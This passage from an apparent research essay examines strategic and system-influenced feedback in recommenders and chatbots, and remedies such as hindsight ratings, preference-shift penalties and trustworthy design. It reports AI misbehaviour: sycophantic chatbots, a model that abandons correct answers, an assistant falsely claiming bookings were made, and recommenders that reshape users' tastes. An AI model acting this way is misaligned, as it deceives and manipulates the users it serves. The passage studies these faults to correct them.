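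The results for planted faults are more reliable than those for real conversations, because the automatic check agreed well with human annotators on planted faults (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but only weakly on real conversations (0.24). The check also measures whether a revision addressed the user's feedback, so it could count a success when a user wrongly "corrects" an accurate answer and the model changes the answer to match. Shapira and colleagues call this behaviour sycophancy.

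Someone else can verify a written correction such as "You left out the condition, so this deletes everything," while a thumbs-up shows only that the user approved. Sincere feedback deserves the most trust when it concerns something the user has seen or tested, and less when the user can't see the error, as with the simulated customers whose assistant falsely claimed to have made their bookings.

Not every change in a user's judgment corrupts it. People ask for advice because they want to think or act differently afterwards. Sharma and colleagues similarly argue that someone who relies on satellite navigation and forgets how to steer by the stars hasn't been disempowered, since they can still go where they want. Sharma and colleagues also accept that people may approve of answers with disempowerment potential because they sincerely want to defer to someone.

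One of their test prompts shows how hard it is to tell disempowering answers from helpful ones. A user with a report due hasn't eaten by one in the afternoon, can't concentrate, and asks the chatbot to "just decide for me". One answer tells the user to eat, take a short break and then work for 45 minutes. The other also recommends eating and then returning to the report, but adds that the user knows best and asks what sounds doable. The grading model classed the first answer as supporting disempowerment, and the reward model scored it higher than the second. A user who gave the first answer a thumbs-up might well stand by that rating the next day.

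Influence can also make feedback more accurate. Suppose a new writer prefers praise to criticism and honestly rates candid answers 0.4 below flattering ones. After several months with a candid chatbot, the writer's work has improved, and they now rate candid answers 0.2 higher than flattering ones, which matches their view on reflection. The chatbot has changed the writer's judgment as much as flattery changed the users in the constructed example, but in the opposite direction. An operator who trusted only ratings from before the chatbot had any influence would use the −0.4 rating and discard the more accurate +0.2.

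## Identifying strategic and influenced feedback, and correcting for each

The operator can't tell whether a listener who doesn't press "like" disliked the song or enjoyed it but didn't want ten more like it. Nor can the operator tell whether a listener who does press it always enjoyed the genre or came to enjoy it after months of promotion. More logs from the same system won't settle either question, because in each case both explanations predict the same clicks. To tell them apart, someone has to change what users believe about the algorithm or what the system shows them.

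### Varying beliefs and exposure

The music-player experiment works because non-strategic users respond to a song the same way whatever they believe about the algorithm. If new information about the algorithm changes how people rate the same songs, at least some of them are strategic. The test also works only because Cen and colleagues chose the songs at random. On a live service, people who pressed "like" more would get different songs, and researchers couldn't tell whether the information or the songs had caused the later clicks.

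Detecting influence requires a different experiment. Researchers randomly assign people to different recommendations for some weeks, then ask everyone to rate the same test songs under the same instructions. If the groups' ratings differ, the recommendations influenced people. Without common test songs, the ratings might differ only because the groups rated different songs.

Strategy and influence can also interact, in which case neither experiment is enough by itself. In this invented example, the figures are the share of test songs from one genre that listeners like:

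| | After an ordinary mix | After months of promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Listeners believe likes won't affect their feed | 30% | 60% |
| Listeners believe likes will affect their feed | 20% | 35% |

A live service that promotes the genre records only the 35%, which happens to be close to the original taste of 30%. But promotion has doubled the genre's appeal, and listeners are holding back likes because they hear so much of the genre. Varying beliefs among these listeners would reveal their honest current taste, 60%. Varying exposure while likes still affect the feed would show a rise of 15 points, half the real change in taste. Only the top left cell shows the original taste, because its listeners haven't been exposed to the promotion and have no reason to hide what they like.

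Real measurements would be less clean, because a message that likes won't affect the feed works only if people believe it and drop their habits. Asking people whether they changed their behaviour doesn't solve the problem either. In the survey after the music-player experiment, 53% of participants said they had probably or definitely behaved differently in the second session. Compared with people told nothing new, the share was 23 percentage points higher among those told that likes mattered and 16 points higher among those told about listening time. If the three groups were about equal in size, roughly 40% of the people told nothing new also reported a change.

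Randomized exposure has a different limit. It shows that a system changed people's tastes, but not whether they are worse off.

### Ranking agents by how much they game

Researchers can sometimes learn about strategic behaviour without running an experiment, by comparing how different agents treat similar cases. *Who's Gaming the System?* (Chang, Warrenburg et al., 2024) develops such a method for health insurance. Insurers in Medicare, the US public programme for older people, report their customers' diagnoses to the government and receive more money for sicker customers. Some report unjustified diagnoses, which costs taxpayers more than $12 billion a year.

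In their model, insurer $p$ has customers with a true diagnosis rate of $d_p^*$ and chooses which rate $d$ to report:

$$\max_{d}\; R(d) - \lambda_p\, c(d - d_p^*).$$

Here $R$ is the payment, $c$ is the cost of departing from the truth, and $\lambda_p$ measures how reluctant the insurer is to game the system. The aim is to find the insurers with the lowest $\lambda_p$.

The reported rate can't pin down $\lambda_p$, because nobody observes the true rate. If all the reported diagnoses are false, the insurer is about as willing to game as the data allow. If they are all true, its reluctance could be unlimited. The reported rate therefore gives only a lower bound on $\lambda_p$, and ranking insurers by that bound can put them in the wrong order. Chang and colleagues show this with $R(d)=d$ and $c(x)=x^2$, for which the best rate to report is $d_p^* + 1/(2\lambda_p)$:

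| | Reluctance $\lambda_p$ | True rate | Reported rate | Lower bound on $\lambda_p$ | Rate it would report for insurer 2's customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer 1 | 10 | 5% | 10% | 5 | 17% |
| Insurer 2 | 30 | 12% | 13.7% | 3.7 | 13.7% |

Insurer 2's customers are sicker, so it reports more diagnoses and has the lower bound, which makes it look like the worse offender. The last column, which follows from the same formula, ranks the insurers correctly. Chang and colleagues prove that this works in general: if two insurers had the same customers, the one more willing to game would report the higher rate.

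Insurers have different customers, so the researchers treat the choice of insurer like a medical treatment and estimate its effect. They train a model to predict a diagnosis from a person's characteristics and insurer. Then they change only the insurer in the model's input and compare the average predictions. Doing this for every pair of insurers gives a ranking.

The method needs strong assumptions. All insurers must face the same payments and the same cost function, apart from $\lambda_p$. The data must include every characteristic that affects both a person's diagnosis and their choice of insurer, and every type of person must have some chance of being with each insurer. Any exaggeration by insurers must be upwards, and gaming must explain every remaining difference between them.

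Chang and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 20 agents and 500 cases each. When the agents served very different populations, auditing the seven agents that one version of the method ranked highest caught 86% of the five worst offenders on average, compared with 52% for a standard anomaly detector. Ranking agents by reported rate did worse than chance when the differences between populations were largest. When all agents served similar populations, the same version of the method had no advantage over the anomaly detector.

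The test on real data is much weaker. The researchers treated each US state as an agent and ranked the states by diabetes diagnoses, using data from 37,893 people with Medicare claims. They then compared the ranking with 104 statistics about state healthcare. The strongest positive correlation was 0.29, with the share of outpatient physical and speech therapy providers that are run for profit ($p=0.036$). Profit is a plausible motive for gaming, but with 104 comparisons, chance alone would produce about four results with p-values at least that low. There was also no record of which states game more, so the ranking remains unconfirmed.

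### What would have to change for ratings

An insurer gains only by reporting more diagnoses, but a listener may overstate or understate how much they like a song. The fan who gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they disliked and the one who withholds likes from a favourite artist distort their ratings in opposite directions, so their distortions cancel out in a comparison of average ratings. A method for ratings would have to measure the size of each person's distortion, regardless of its direction.

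The method also assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics have the same true diagnosis rate, but two listeners of the same age with similar histories can honestly disagree about a song. For music, it would make more sense to replace the comparison between insurers with a comparison of each listener's own ratings on two matched sets of songs, one rated when they believe their likes will shape their feed and the other when they don't. This requires many ratings per person, which a music service might collect but a chatbot that receives one heart per thousand messages could not.

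The hardest assumption to carry over is that gaming explains all the remaining differences. If a chatbot has flattered one group of users for months, those users will rate flattery higher than similar users elsewhere, and the method would rank them as the worst gamers even though their ratings are sincere. Adding past exposure to the list of characteristics doesn't fully solve this, because users' earlier clicks helped determine what they saw, but randomizing exposure would.

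Chang and colleagues warn that rankings like theirs could lead to unfair accusations, especially against individuals. They suggest running such a system alongside existing audits at first, without acting on its results.

### Penalizing changes in taste

An operator who is worried about influence can try to predict it before releasing a new recommender. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, describe a way to do this with ordinary logs. They represent a user's tastes at time $t$ by a vector $u_t$ and an item by a vector $x$, so that the item is worth $x\cdot u_t$ to the user. Their method has five steps:

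1. Assume a rule for how tastes produce choices. In their experiments, users are exponentially more likely to choose items they value more.
2. Train a model on past recommendations and choices to estimate each user's next tastes. Nobody observes tastes directly, so the model learns by predicting choices through the assumed rule.
3. Simulate the new recommender. The model predicts a user's choice from the first set of recommendations, adds it to the user's history, updates the estimated tastes and repeats.
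4. Pick some changes in taste to treat as safe, and measure how far the simulated changes depart from them.
5. Train the recommender on the simulated users, with a reward that includes the safe tastes.

Carroll and colleagues use two safe baselines. One is the user's initial tastes, $u_0$, and the other is $u_t^{\text{rand}}$, the tastes the user would have developed if the system had recommended items at random. At each step, the recommender's reward for the item $x_t$ that the user chooses is

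$$x_t\cdot u_t \;+\; \nu_1\, x_t\cdot u_0 \;+\; \nu_2\, x_t\cdot u_t^{\text{rand}},$$

where $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set the weight of each baseline. A recommender that teaches people to love one genre and then serves it scores well on the first term. It scores badly on the others unless people would have enjoyed the genre anyway.

The method was tested on simulated users because the test required knowing the users' true tastes. The table gives total scores over a series of recommendations.

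| Recommender | By current tastes | By initial tastes | By tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes the next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty, trained on the learned user model | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 |

Without a penalty, the recommender that plans ahead gets the most enthusiastic users, but only by changing their tastes so much that they would have found its choices worthless at the start. The penalty lowers its score, measured by users' current tastes, by about 30% and prevents most of the damage. The results in the last row are nearly as good, and they matter most in practice because a real operator would have only a learned model of its users.

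However, that learned model overestimated the performance of the recommender it was meant to detect. For a planning recommender trained on it without a penalty, it estimated a total of 7.17 across the three scores, when the true total was 3.36. It still ranked the penalized version higher. Carroll and colleagues also designed the simulated users so that changing their tastes would benefit the recommender, which won't be true everywhere.

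The harder problem is deciding which changes in taste are natural. Using initial tastes as the baseline treats all learning as damage. If a writer came to appreciate candid criticism after months with a candid chatbot, that change would count against the chatbot. The previous recommender may also have produced the initial tastes in the logs.

Random recommendations allow people to change, but they aren't neutral either. If 80% of a service's catalogue is pop, random songs will mostly be pop. Carroll and colleagues use random recommendations as a stand-in for how tastes would develop if a user could consider everything available and choose freely, because nobody can collect data on such a user. They describe their baselines as a cautious list of changes that are probably harmless, so the penalty will also discourage some good changes that aren't on it.

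The method also misreads strategic users because it treats choices as evidence of taste. The viewer who skips comedies to get a better horror feed would appear to have no interest in comedy. The penalty would then protect that false profile, and if the viewer later started clicking on comedies, the model would record this as a change in taste. A good fit to the data wouldn't reveal the mistake because strategic clicks can be just as predictable as honest ones.

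### Removing the reason to strategize

An operator can try to make strategic feedback pointless instead of detecting it. Cen and colleagues point out that looking for a cleaner signal tends to fail. If people manage their likes, a platform may start tracking how fast they scroll, but once they find out, they will manage their scrolling too and trust the platform less. They propose that platforms aim to be trustworthy in a specific sense.

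Let $W(q)$ be a user's long-run payoff from responding with policy $q$, in the worst case over what the platform may come to believe. With $q_N$ for the non-strategic policy and $q^*$ for the strategic one, a platform is $\kappa$-trustworthy for that user if

$$W(q^*) \le W(q_N) \qquad\text{and}\qquad W(q_N) \ge \kappa.$$

The left-hand condition means that the user gains nothing by strategizing. A platform that recommended only videos everyone hates would also meet this condition, because users would ignore every video and planning couldn't help them do better. The condition on $\kappa$ rules this out by requiring that honest users also do reasonably well.

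In the film example, the platform isn't trustworthy for the viewer at any $\kappa$. Clicking honestly gives the viewer 0.40 per film in the mixed feed, while skipping comedies gives about 0.59 in the horror feed. If the platform lets viewers pick the horror feed from a menu instead of inferring the choice from clicks, the viewer can click honestly on the occasional comedy and still get just under 0.60, so hiding the interest in comedy gains nothing.

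Offering several algorithms, one of the two measures that Cen and colleagues recommend, also helps people whose tastes depend on their mood. In *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Trust in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and Mądry describe a user who usually wants one kind of film but sometimes wants another, and who stops giving feedback in the less common mood to avoid confusing the system. Even a platform that knows about both moods has to guess which one applies on a given night, so they suggest that it ask the user.

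They also recommend giving users an easy way to say when recommendations aren't working. A music service could add a button meaning "I like this song, but don't play more like it". The listener who withholds likes could then report enjoying a song and control the feed separately.

These measures help only with the motives they address. Someone who hides an interest to protect their privacy may keep hiding it however good the feed is. Some users try to influence what other people see, and a better personal feed gives them no reason to stop. Chatbot users who share one model can still disagree about how it should behave, which is the problem the pessimistic median addresses.

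Trustworthiness does not prevent influence either. Take the model in which a listener's rating of a style of music rises from 0.2 to 0.96 after thirty recommendations. If a service plays that style regardless of feedback, listeners have no reason to misreport, and once their tastes have changed they are almost perfectly happy. Judged by long-run ratings, the service would meet the definition of trustworthiness with a $\kappa$ of 0.9, although the music is worth only 0.2 by the listener's original tastes. The definition assumes fixed payoffs, so an operator who applies it where tastes can change has to decide whether to measure payoffs by the original tastes or the changed ones. Carroll and colleagues faced the same choice of baseline.

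### Asking later

Feedback may improve if people give it after seeing the outcome. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with chatbots that advise shoppers. A customer who needs a television with 8K resolution, for example, has to ask the chatbot which models have it. The chatbot can get a good rating at the end of the conversation by saying that they all do.

The researchers trained two versions of a small open model, Llama-3-8B, one on ratings given straight after the conversation and the other on ratings given after the customer had bought something and learned how it turned out. In training, a language model played the customers, simulated the outcomes and gave the ratings. The researchers then tested both versions with 200 people. A customer's utility was −1 if the product they bought failed their requirement, 0 if they bought nothing, and otherwise the lowest price of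 a suitable product divided by the price they paid.

| | Rating straight away (1–5) | Rating after the outcome (1–5) | Utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Trained on ratings after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The two chatbots received almost identical immediate ratings, so an operator who collected only those ratings would see no reason to prefer the second chatbot. The first chatbot's immediate ratings had no significant correlation with utility.

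Liang and colleagues attribute the improvement to where the prediction of the outcome comes from. A customer who rates straight away has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess. If the customer sees the real outcome before rating, nothing the chatbot says can change whether the television has 8K. A simulated outcome also works, even if the simulator is imperfect, as long as its prediction doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer.

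The method works best for mistakes that later become visible. People in the human study who didn't buy anything learned nothing new before their second rating, so that rating couldn't reveal advice that had wrongly put them off a purchase. A later rating also won't help if the system has lastingly changed what someone believes or values, as it did for most of the Claude users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Strategic users can distort a later rating just as they would an immediate one, since both train the system.

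Operators also need to know how often people change their minds for no particular reason. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared the same pairs of chatbot answers in two sessions and preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called one slightly better. If a third of ratings reverse after a week, ordinary inconsistency may therefore be the only cause. To measure the effect of hindsight, researchers would need a second group who rate again after the same delay without learning the outcome.

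### Asking someone else

People who took no part in a conversation have no feed of their own to influence through their ratings, and the chatbot hasn't had a chance to win them over. Their ratings may avoid both kinds of error, but they know less about what the user wanted and can be poor judges of particular qualities. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026) found a strong halo effect when outsiders rated transcripts. Their ratings of many separate qualities reflected a single overall impression. An outsider who enjoys a warm, flattering answer may therefore rate it as more useful too.

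The instructions given to outside raters also matter. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) collected ratings from the users and from three outsiders per conversation, who were told to judge it as if they were the users. Researchers can use such data to check how far the two kinds of rating agree. But outsiders who successfully imagine themselves as the user may also be charmed by the same compliments. If the aim is to correct for influence, it would be better to ask them whether the answer is accurate and what it leaves out.

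More specific questions can help with users' own ratings too, because a single thumbs-up combines how well users felt understood with how useful they found the advice. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot and then chose one to continue with, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. They were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

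Operators can also measure influence directly instead of inferring it from approval. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports user studies that recorded people's opinions, their confidence in those opinions, and their ratings of the chatbot. People rated an objective version lower on respect and satisfaction than the ordinary version and two sycophantic versions. The odds that a discussion made them less confident were about five times as high with the objective version as with the ordinary one, though the estimate is imprecise (95% interval 1.9 to 13.6). Whether losing confidence is good depends on whether the person was right to begin with. Still, an operator who tracks opinions and confidence along with ratings can see when a chatbot earns approval by leaving people's views alone, which ratings alone would not show.

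### What each remedy does to the other error

Most of these remedies correct one kind of error and leave the other in place or make it worse:

| Remedy | Error it corrects | Data it needs | Effect on the other error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down-weighting strategic users | Strategic misreporting | A way to identify strategic users or groups | Can give influenced users more weight |
| Trustworthy design | Strategic misreporting, by removing the motive | Users' choices between algorithms, and their complaints | Leaves influence in place |
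| Pessimistic median | Exaggeration by a few labelers | Many comparisons from each labeler | Follows the majority, even if the system has influenced it |
| Penalizing changes in taste | Influence | Logs from varied recommenders, a model of choice and a baseline | Can mistake strategy for taste and protect a false profile |
| Rating after the outcome | Misjudgments that later become visible | Real or simulated outcomes | Leaves the motive to strategize |
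| Ratings by outsiders | Influence of the conversation on the user, and the user's own strategy | Transcripts and specific questions | May add the outsiders' own biases or motives |

Filters on training data belong with the remedies for influence and share their main weakness, because a filter has to recognize the harm.

Down-weighting looks like the safest of these remedies, since it only reduces the influence of people who misreport. But the weights are relative, so it also increases the share of everyone else. Let $p$ be the strategic share of users, and let $i_S$ and $i_N$ be the shares of strategic and non-strategic users whose judgment the system has changed. If each strategic user counts $w$ times as much as a non-strategic one, influenced users supply

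$$\frac{w\,p\,i_S + (1-p)\,i_N}{w\,p + (1-p)}$$

of the total weight. This rises as $w$ falls whenever $i_N$ is larger than $i_S$. Suppose 30% of users are strategic, and the system has influenced 20% of them and 60% of the others. Influenced users supply 48% of the weight if everyone counts equally, 56% if strategic users count a quarter as much, and 60% if the operator drops them. In the earlier example where dropping strategic users made flattery look preferable, giving them just 10% less weight would already have reversed the result.

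Down-weighting strategic users helps with both errors if those users are more heavily influenced than the others. If both groups are equally influenced, down-weighting leaves the share of influenced feedback unchanged.

Correcting individual ratings can also introduce error. Suppose 40 of 100 listeners give a song a like, and the operator assumes that a third of the people who enjoyed it withheld theirs. The corrected figure is 60. If nobody withheld a like, the operator has overstated the song's appeal by half. This is the ratings version of the over-defense that Lv and colleagues describe.

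An operator who wants to discount strategic users therefore needs to know how much the system has influenced each group. Researchers can measure this with the experiment that varies beliefs and exposure together, if they first use separate sessions to find out whose ratings respond to messages about the algorithm. They can then compare the effect of exposure on those people with its effect on people whose ratings hardly respond.
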